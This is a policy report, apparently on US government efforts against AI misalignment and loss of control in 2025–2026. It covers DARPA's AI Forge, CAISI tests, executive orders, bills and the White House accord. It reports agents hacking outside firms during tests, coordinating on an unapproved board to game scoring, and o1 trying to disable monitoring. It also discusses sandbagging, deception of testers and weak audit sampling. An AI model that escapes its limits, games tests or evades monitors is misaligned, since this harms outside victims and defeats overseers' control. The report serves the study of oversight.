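AI Forge's research differs from DARPA's earlier work on trustworthy AI. In 2017 DARPA began Assured Autonomy, a program that looked for ways to keep checking the safety of vehicles and other machines that learn. The 2019 research plan listed a newer DARPA program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. In that program, "deception" meant an attacker fooling an AI system, for example with an altered image, while in AI Forge's control thrust it means an AI system fooling the people who test it.

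The closer precedent for research on misalignment is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program of 2023. NSF capped its larger awards at $1.5 million over up to four years, while AI Forge's first cycle allowed the same amount for one year. Faster spending should help teams that need to hire engineers and run large experiments right away. It suits theoretical work less well, because a doctorate takes longer than a year and a proof about how systems behave may too.

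NSF's purpose has changed too. AI Forge devotes a thrust to adversaries, which the 2023 call left out, and assumes that its research will speed the adoption of AI. NSF now takes part through its technology directorate, whose mission is American competitiveness. The directorate's head expects the work to benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans".

Britain took a more direct approach. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million (roughly $20 million) from public and private partners that was open to researchers outside Britain. That is half the figure for AI Forge, but the whole fund is for alignment and control. AI Forge's total also has to cover defense against attackers and other military problems, so the two governments may be spending similar amounts on the behavior of the models themselves.

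### Military needs and commercial neglect

DARPA justifies the program by arguing that industry will not do the research. It wrote in June that these problems "lack immediate commercial applications", and Marge told his audience that "the market will not solve this organically".

The argument is strong for problems specific to defense, such as certifying a model for use in combat or keeping an agent from carrying secrets between classified networks. It is weaker for the problems in the table of model conduct. Anthropic helped produce the *Sleeper Agents* study of deceptive models, and OpenAI arranged for Apollo Research to test o1. Companies whose agents have broken into other firms' computers also have a commercial reason to prevent a repeat. But companies tend to lack a reason to publish unflattering results or let independent researchers check them. University teams could publish and check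 such results, provided the companies' seats on the advisory board do not discourage projects that might embarrass them. DARPA offers companies the chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems, which gives them influence over the tests their own models will face.

Military sponsorship could also affect what counts as success. Two of the five control challenges require safeguards that work without degrading the mission. A system that pauses an agent whenever it behaves oddly will sometimes pause it unnecessarily. A hospital might accept many false alarms, while a commander under fire would want very few, so military-funded researchers might tune their methods to interrupt less often. Civilian users could later adjust the methods to interrupt more often, but they would inherit benchmarks that favor the military's choice.

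AI Forge also defines failure mainly from the operator's point of view. A civilian program might give more attention to people who never chose to use the system, such as the owner of a computer that a runaway agent attacks. DARPA's sandbox challenge aims to prevent harm outside the sandbox, but most of the agenda concerns whether the military gets the behavior it wants.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a broader form of this criticism, arguing that AI developers have engaged in "safety revisionism", replacing established safety methods and terms with ill-defined ones that speed up military adoption while lowering safety standards. The paper appeared more than a year before AI Forge's agenda, so it does not assess the program. DARPA's broad use of "control" fits the complaint about terminology. But the agenda also calls for rigorous evidence that officials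 could use to decide whether to certify a system, as traditional safety engineering requires.

The criticism applies better to what may happen before the research is finished. AI Forge sets no level of risk above which the military must wait to deploy agents, and the Action Plan urged the Defense Department to automate suitable tasks quickly. Officials could fund research on why agents cannot yet be trusted while deploying them.

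The case for a similar program could also rest on the need for general confidence in AI, without making the armed forces the main customer. Six weeks before the Action Plan came out, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, called for research on emergent AI behavior so that both government and business could rely on these systems. It proposed a research consortium and flexible funding, which resemble AI Forge's forum and short projects, as well as a fellowship to train researchers. No official document credits the memo.

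AI Forge's publication terms are the best answer to the objection. The program treats the work as fundamental research, which researchers can normally publish, and asks teams to release their results under permissive open-source licenses. A civilian laboratory could therefore use a better test for deception even if the Navy had suggested the problem.

### The research plan, the hackathon and the priorities memo

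The Action Plan also recommended that the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, part of a series that began in 2016, prioritize interpretability, control and robustness. The government had asked the public for ideas for a "2025" edition in April 2025, before the Action Plan came out. In January 2026 the House committee cited only that request as progress, so the new edition had probably not been published by then.

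The delay mattered less than it would have in 2016, because AI Forge gave the three fields a lead agency without waiting for the plan. A strategic plan would still have had the advantage of addressing all the agencies that fund AI research, while AI Forge depends mainly on two of them and on a program manager who may leave.

The White House can also direct research money through a memo it sends agencies each year on which research to favor in their next budget requests. It issued the memo for the 2027 budget in September 2025, two months after the Action Plan. The memo for 2028 is an annex to the White House's *Science A New Golden Age* (2026), a report on American research published in July. Such memos can take effect faster than a strategic plan, but even one that listed all three fields would only influence what agencies request, because Congress decides what they get.

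There is less evidence of follow-up on the hackathon than on the other two tasks. The Action Plan named five federal organizers but put none of them in charge. The House committee's paper matches several of the plan's recommendations with later programs, including $100 million for remotely operated laboratories, but its summary does not mention the hackathon. That is weak evidence that no hackathon took place, since the summary leaves out other things and an agency could have held a similar event under another name. A hackathon would have been the cheapest and quickest of the three tasks, needing little more than a few models, some computers and a weekend.

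## Federal testing, statutes and appropriations, 2025–2026

As of late November 2026, DARPA had not announced any AI Forge awards, so federal evidence on how current models behave came mainly from agencies' own tests. CAISI, the renamed safety institute at NIST, did most of the published testing. It evaluated how capable models were and how easily people could manipulate them, and it asked the public about models that "pursue misaligned objectives" without any attacker. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a separate testing process based on models' hacking skill and put NSA in charge of its main decision. Members of Congress included loss of control in several bills, but none has become law.

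### What CAISI measured

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and four American models. To test whether agents could be hijacked, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, which the Action Plan had asked it to study.

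In the hijacking and safeguard tests, an attacker or a malicious user caused the bad behavior. The test for government narratives involved no attacker, but a Chinese model that repeats the official line is probably doing what its developer intended, or at least accepts, so the result is not evidence of misalignment.

CAISI came closer to studying models' own conduct in December 2025, when its staff wrote about agents that cheat on evaluations by exploiting flaws in a task or its scoring. Such agents game their specifications without being told to. The staff were mainly concerned that cheating makes scores inaccurate, but evaluators could also test conduct by using transcripts from these evaluations to check how often a model cheats and whether it hides this.

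In slides for a March 2026 meeting, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Research on misaligned models would fit only under secure deployment.

CAISI has not announced any test of whether a model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. Its tests of agents on software and hacking tasks, like the joint tests of 2024, measure skill, not whether an agent stays within its instructions. CAISI may have done more testing than it has published. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about tests and did not cover every frontier developer.

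### Misaligned objectives without an attacker

On 8 January 2026 the government published CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which invited comments on how to make agents secure. CAISI divided the new risks from agents into three categories: attacks on a model through its training data or the material it reads, deliberately planted backdoors, and harmful behavior by "uncompromised models", such as models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives".

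This is one of the clearest statements about misalignment in any US government document. The institute's 2024 draft guidance on misuse covered only harm that people cause deliberately. CAISI's request, by contrast, asked the public not to send comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks. For misuse, it referred readers to the second draft of the guidance, published in January 2025.

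The request covers misalignment only where it threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information and systems, the traditional concerns of computer security. An agent that prepares a company's accounts would breach confidentiality if it emailed the payroll file to an outside service because that service calculates taxes faster. If it then deleted the log that recorded the email, it would damage the integrity of the company's records. The request would also cover an agent that copied its own secret weights to a rented server. It would probably not cover an agent that persuaded its user to make a bad investment, even if the agent had learned to do so against its developer's wishes.

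CAISI's questions were useful for all three categories. It asked how operators could restrict where an agent can act, monitor it, require human approval for important actions and reverse what it has done. It also mentioned designs that use trusted models, which resemble what safety researchers call AI control. But none of the questions dealt specifically with misaligned objectives, so a respondent could answer them all while considering only hackers.

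CAISI received comments until 9 March and published a summary in the spring. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents pose new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organizations share information and promote standards. The request did not produce a test that officials could run on a model.

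### A benchmark based on hacking skill

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic showed that its Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in software. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mostly about defending computer systems, but one section sets up a way for the government to examine advanced models early.

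The Treasury, NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer can then choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure such as power companies and banks can find and fix weaknesses before criminals get similar tools. The order does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

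NIST, which had been the center of federal model testing since 2023, has only a consulting role under the order. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the order with a May draft that Trump rejected and describes that role as a late addition. The draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations and allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

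Giving the decision to NSA makes sense for a hacking benchmark because the agency has long experience of offensive cyber operations and can keep the test questions secret, so developers cannot train models on them. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the agencies can do the work. It notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, and argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. It also asks what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a flaw. The order doesn't address either case, so the developer could apparently go ahead with the release.

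On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to tell Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted on a tip from another company about a way around the models' restrictions. The episode showed that the government could restrict a model without the new benchmark, and that developers were under some pressure to cooperate even though cooperation was nominally voluntary.

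### What a cyber benchmark would miss

A skill test can miss a model that is dangerous because of its conduct. Suppose a developer has one model that is an excellent hacker but reliably stays within its instructions, and another that is mediocre at hacking but has learned to hide its mistakes. Only the first would score above the benchmark's threshold. If the developer uses the second to write and review code for the developer's next model, it could do serious damage without breaking into anything, because it already has access. It might approve faulty code or falsify the results of a safety test.

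The 30-day period comes before release to outside partners, so it also would not cover a model that a company uses only internally, however capable. The agent incidents that companies disclosed from July 2026 happened during training or testing, before any release.

A cyber test still offers some protection against loss of control. To leave a sealed network, steal a password or disable a monitoring program, an agent needs many of the same skills as a human hacker. A model with weak hacking skills is therefore less able to escape from a well-secured developer, whatever its goals. Testers might also see misconduct if they gave an agent a list of permitted targets and it attacked something else. The order does not restrict what officials may examine during the 30 days, so they could also test a covered model for deception.

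These benefits depend on the testers looking for such behavior. If they record only whether the model broke into the target, an agent that also attacked a forbidden machine could get the same score as one that didn't. A model that deliberately performed badly could stay below the threshold and never receive the closer examination.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether the administration had misaligned models in mind. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published in Arms Control Today, Klare (2026) counts "rogue behavior" by advanced models among the reasons for the administration's change of approach, but cites no official who gave that reason. He uses the term for cases in which models got around limits set by programmers. The order's policy statement is about hardening systems "against external threats" and protecting American technology from theft. Its section on crime tells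 the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. That wording doesn't fit an agent that breaks in without instructions, because the crimes listed generally require a person with criminal intent. The Congressional Research Service also sees a continuing shift from AI safety, which includes aligning models with human values, toward security against outside threats.

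### The August deadlines

The benchmark and the voluntary framework were due by 1 August 2026, but it is unclear from the public record whether agencies met the deadline. In early August, the trade publication TechTarget reported that the benchmark was expected to focus on models that can find and exploit vulnerabilities by themselves. It was unclear how voluntary the process would be for companies that sell to the government. Klare's September article says the order authorizes NSA to designate models but does not name any model that NSA has designated.

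Some secrecy is unavoidable because the benchmark is classified and the order requires the government to protect the confidentiality of any model it receives. Agencies could have met the deadline without telling the public. They could still publish how many models they tested and how many crossed the threshold without revealing test questions or company secrets, but the order does not require this. On the four questions about follow-through, the order assigned a clear task with a deadline but provided no new money, and any result may stay secret. The task was also about cyber risk, so even complete success would not produce a result on misalignment.

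### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress dealt with human control more directly in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1535, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gave the defense secretary until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee of senior officials. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee, which must meet at least every three months.

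The committee must prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence. Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that the law does not define that term. The committee must also forecast how the technology will develop, study what adversaries may do with it, and write a strategy for adopting and overseeing it.

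The strategy must describe "ethical, policy, and technical guardrails" that would maintain appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical" and prevent misuse. The phrase "to the extent practical" gives the Pentagon wide discretion. A human decision might be impractical because a missile arrives too fast, or because checking an agent's work takes staff that a commander would rather use elsewhere.

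The strategy must also cover "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence", which is close to the opposite of loss of control. Congress included this phrase in a requirement to assess how AI could affect commanders, so the committee has to study this capability, but the law does not require military systems to have it.

The committee must send its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. Until that part is published, the public cannot judge whether the committee considered models that resist correction or mainly discussed how to adopt AI faster. The law's requirements for the committee expire at the end of 2027, so Congress would have 11 months to act on the report before then.

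Another part of the act could lead to tests. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) describes a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to assess the AI models the department uses. The team must assess major systems by 2028. The summary does not list any behaviors the team must test for.

*AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which tested o1 for OpenAI. Defense and intelligence agencies would add tests for scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own goals, to the testing they already do when they buy equipment. They would also test whether their control measures worked, comparing the results with an acceptable failure rate set in advance.

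The proposal suits the Pentagon because its testers already evaluate engines and missiles this way. For example, a test plan might allow a logistics agent to exceed its permissions in no more than one of every 1,000 tasks. If testers saw no violations in 3,000 independent trials, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate was below that limit. But the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in trials as in service. Unlike an engine, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested, so agencies would need to disguise some trials or monitor agents after deployment.

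### Defining loss of control in a bill

Senators Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat of Connecticut, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a testing program within 90 days for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. The program would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents includes loss of control, scheming, weaponization by adversaries and serious harm to the labor market.

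Hawley and Blumenthal define a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system acts against its instructions, breaks its operators' rules, changes its safety constraints without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues goals its operators didn't intend, subverts oversight or shutdown, or otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

Only the part about subverting oversight or shutdown is close to the strict meaning of loss of control. The part about unintended goals describes misalignment, which may be easy to correct. The part about instructions would cover even a chatbot that wrote 150 words when asked for 100. It would also cover an agent hijacked by an attacker, since the agent would be breaking its operator's rules. In October 2026, federal agencies defined a control incident more narrowly, as significant and uninstructed actions.

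The broad definition would do less harm here than in a law that punished developers for every incident, because it mainly determines what the testers study. They would still need to separate trivial cases from serious ones, or almost every model would be nearly certain to "lose control". The definition of scheming is more useful. It covers attempts to deceive designers or operators, including by hiding "true capabilities and objectives". Testers would therefore have to consider whether a model was deliberately doing badly, a possibility that the institute's 2024 draft guidance on misuse did not address.

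The bill would make participation mandatory. The Energy Department could demand a model's code, training data and weights, and a company that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Testers could use the weights to examine a model's internal workings. But the bill does not set a standard that a model has to pass, so a company that complied fully could release a model that had schemed throughout the tests. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, possibly including licenses.

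The bill also requires the department to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including possible nationalization. Opponents would probably object most to this requirement and to the demand for model weights, which would put some of the companies' most valuable secrets on government computers. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

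### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, uses similar ideas but applies them only to much more serious harm. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led a group of three members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a larger proposal, the Great American AI Act.

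The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control of such developer or a user". In this definition the model is plainly the one evading control, whereas the 2023 order's clause on evading human control could have meant a person or a model.

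Developers would also have to be ready to identify and respond to "critical safety incidents", which include any "loss of control" of a frontier model. The bill does not define "loss of control" and, unlike in its definition of catastrophic risk, does not require any deaths or damage. Developers and officials could disagree about whether an agent that escaped a test for two days was out of control.

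Deception by a model counts as an incident if the model uses it against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The drafters excluded deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", so Apollo's results, in which o1 tried to disable its monitoring, would not count. The exclusion protects companies that look for deception, since they might stop looking if every discovery became an official incident. But it also keeps results that may be the earliest warning from triggering the incident process. Deception during an ordinary hacking exercise could still count, because such an exercise isn't designed to elicit it.

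Developers with enough revenue and AI spending would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire independent auditors each year to check that they follow it. They would have to decide whether a model was safe enough to use internally as well as whether to release it, which would fill a gap in Trump's voluntary process. Outside organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess the very largest developers. According to BillTrack50, another tracker, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders suspending models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers in areas such as risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

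The standard for acceptable risk is open to criticism. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a company expected a model to produce $50 billion in benefits and estimated a 1 percent chance that it would cause $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would reject a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a disaster. The probability estimate would also be very uncertain, because nobody has observed a large-scale loss of control.

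According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, and it was still pending there at the entry's last update.

### CAISI's budget

Either bill would need money to work, and Congress has so far given federal model testing very little.

| Budget year | Requested for AISI or CAISI | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None; the budget request came before the institute existed | Up to $10 million |
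| 2025 | Almost $50 million | About $10 million |
| 2026 | Part of a request of $831.9 million for all of NIST | Up to $10 million |
| 2027 | $28 million | Not settled by June 2026 |

The 2025 figure is the least certain. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026), a company blog post, gives $10 million for that year, but it also says CAISI received $55 million for 2026, a sum that covers NIST's AI work as a whole. The explanatory statement quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. The administration had proposed cutting NIST's overall budget by about $628 million, according to the agency's *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

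The administration again proposed deep cuts at NIST for 2027, except in AI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests $73 million for AI, up from $56 million, and 34 more positions, but would reduce spending on quantum science, biotechnology and basic measurement research. The whole increase would go to CAISI, whose budget would rise from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. They do not explain why the $11 million figure is $1 million above the limit in the explanatory statement.

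The money would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, analyzing leading Chinese models and assessing the state of AI progress. Misalignment and loss of control are not on the list. A group of U.S. House members (2026) did mention interpretability, along with testing, security and evaluation, in an April letter asking for more money for NIST.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May. According to Gates and Szakal, the bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested. The Senate still had to write its own version.

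A separate bill would make CAISI permanent. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte, its sponsor, said that was too little and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

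The authorized amount would be $8 million a year below what the administration requested for 2027 alone, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The center's tasks would remain focused on security. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes its job as evaluating "AI-related national and economic security risks" and strengthening voluntary work with industry. CAISI could study misaligned agents under that mandate, and its January request for information covered them, but staff would have to choose to spend part of a small budget on them.

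## The 2026 agent incidents, the White House accord and the super intelligence orders

In July 2026, AI companies began to disclose that their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. In the autumn the White House responded with a voluntary accord, an executive order that renamed the technology, and a group of senior officials to coordinate policy.

### Agents that attacked real companies

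On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began during an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released. In OpenAI's words, the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so the models had been instructed to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

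METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. CAISI's staff had written about similar behavior in December 2025, describing agents that exploit flaws in a test's scoring.

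Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during tests it had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported. Meta and Google also made disclosures. TechRadar's tally of unauthorized actions by four developers' agents includes only those the companies noticed and chose to make public.

### Misalignment, weak security or negligence?

No federal agency is known to have published a finding on the cause of any of these incidents by early December. The closest to an official view is the October guidance on control incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA, which covers only uninstructed actions and is not about any particular case. The agencies' definition depends on whether an agent broke the operator's limits on the task. A test of hacking skill does not authorize an attack on a real company, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it said its agents had been told to hack.

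The Hugging Face breach was a security failure, because the test environment did not contain the agents, and a case of misalignment, because the agents pursued something their operators had not intended. Whether it was also negligence depends on what OpenAI's managers knew. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. No official inquiry had publicly confirmed or rejected that report. If the report is accurate, the company would look careless, but the breach would still be a case of misalignment.

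Congress responded quickly, but with a bill that did not quite address the problem. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require developers of the most expensive systems to keep the ability to shut them down. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident to the Homeland Security Department. The department could order a slowdown or shutdown and fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

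Yet the bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face breach. As Broadband Breakfast points out, a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and a covered system is one that a company offers to others. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model. Exempting tests makes sense if the aim is to let companies provoke bad behavior safely, but the exemption would need to end when the agent leaves the test.

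### What the accord asks of companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at a meeting with technology executives. The other signatories were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the July 2023 commitments.

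The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text that the White House posted. The signatories wrote that companies need controls "to ensure that their technology behaves as intended" and agreed to four "layers of controls and audits".

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the accord leaves open |
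|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Which behavior to look for, and what result should stop a model |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Whether the team can halt a training run |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls operate "as intended" | Who qualifies, how often they test and who sees the results |
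| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that problems get fixed | What makes a committee independent |

The word "alignment" is a notable addition. The 2025 AI Action Plan had barely applied it to models, and the July 2023 commitments covered models' capabilities but not their tendencies. A company that honors the accord has to consider both, during training as well as before release.

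The signatories narrowed the commitment, however, by asking companies to monitor capabilities and alignment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". A company could reasonably conclude that it should check whether a model misbehaves when it handles network tools or pathogen data, and pay less attention to whether it misreports its own test results. The word "like" allows companies to monitor other areas but doesn't require them to. The accord does not mention deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown.

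"Unintended" is ambiguous in a different way, because it covers both misalignment and misuse. An agent that breaks into a company during a test does something its developer did not intend, but so does a criminal who uses a chatbot to break into a bank. A company could therefore respond to the clause on hacking by working only on blocking malicious users. The October guidance from the three agencies avoids this problem by distinguishing actions that someone instructed from those that no one did.

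### Who audits, what becomes public and what follows a failure

Under the accord, each company arranges its own outside audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. This is a workable way to start, because few organizations have the expertise and nobody has settled on the right tests, but it means the companies will write the standards by which auditors judge them.

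The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. Suppose a company's control is to have staff read a random 2 percent of its agents' work sessions, and in one session out of 10,000 an agent attacks an outside firm. There is a 98 percent chance that nobody reads that session. An auditor who confirms that staff read 2 percent of sessions could still truthfully report that the control works as intended. An evaluator who also tried to get a misbehaving agent past the reviewers would learn much more. The accord permits this test but does not require it.

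The reports go to the board committee, and the accord does not require companies to publish them or send them to the government. This is a weaker requirement than in the July 2023 commitments, in which companies promised public reports on new models that included their safety evaluations. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but outsiders would have to base that confidence on the existence of the audits without seeing the findings.

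Under the accord, the company must ensure that somebody fixes the problem after a failure. The accord sets no deadline or penalty, and it does not provide for pausing a model or telling the victim. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding.

Breaking the accord could still have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers who advise companies, explains that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices if it broke its public promises. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, could act if the gap between promise and practice amounted to a material misrepresentation. The lawyers also expect the four layers to spread to companies that did not sign, through contracts, insurance policies and arguments about what counts as reasonable care.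 All of these routes depend on someone discovering the breach, which is harder when audit results stay private.

### Did the incidents produce this wording?

The timing and wording of the clause on hacking suggest that the incidents led to it. Companies had been disclosing break-ins by their agents for ten weeks when Trump and the executives signed the accord. The July 2023 commitments mentioned cyber capabilities, and the Action Plan mentioned cyberattacks, but neither included a request for companies to stop their models from hacking in ways nobody intended. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face fits that description.

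Basu made the same connection, describing the accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, an ANI report in The Tribune, linked the meeting to technology leaders' suggestions that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control. The two explanations are compatible, since the break-ins had given executives a reason to suggest slowing down.

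The cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats listed in the rest of the first layer closely match the risks that the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on in June 2025. The administration had therefore settled on those priorities a year before the Hugging Face attack. The layers of internal checking, outside audit and board oversight resemble how banks organize risk management, and would suit almost any danger.

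The accord does not mention any incident and no drafting history is public, so the claim that the incidents led to its clause on hacking is an inference. The evidence for a link is strong for that clause but weak for the rest of the accord. The incidents may also have influenced the choice of a voluntary instrument less than one might expect. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House created a process for examining advanced models in June, apparently in reaction to cyber risks, and then "went in the other direction" in September while calls for regulation were growing.

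### Executive Order 14434 and the missing definition

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the same day as the accord. It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allows. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the order applies, but agencies do not have to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. The administration says today's systems do far more than people imagined when scientists coined "artificial intelligence" 70 years ago. The administration had already used the new term for a dialogue with China that it announced on 25 September.

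For now the new term has the same meaning as the old one, which a 2020 statute defines. Arnold & Porter advise companies that the order changes very little immediately, since it imposes no duty on private parties and carries no penalty. Trump's statements go much further than the order does. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considers people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". On 27 October he promised to ban the term in official documents "and everything else". IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) points out that the order does not do this.

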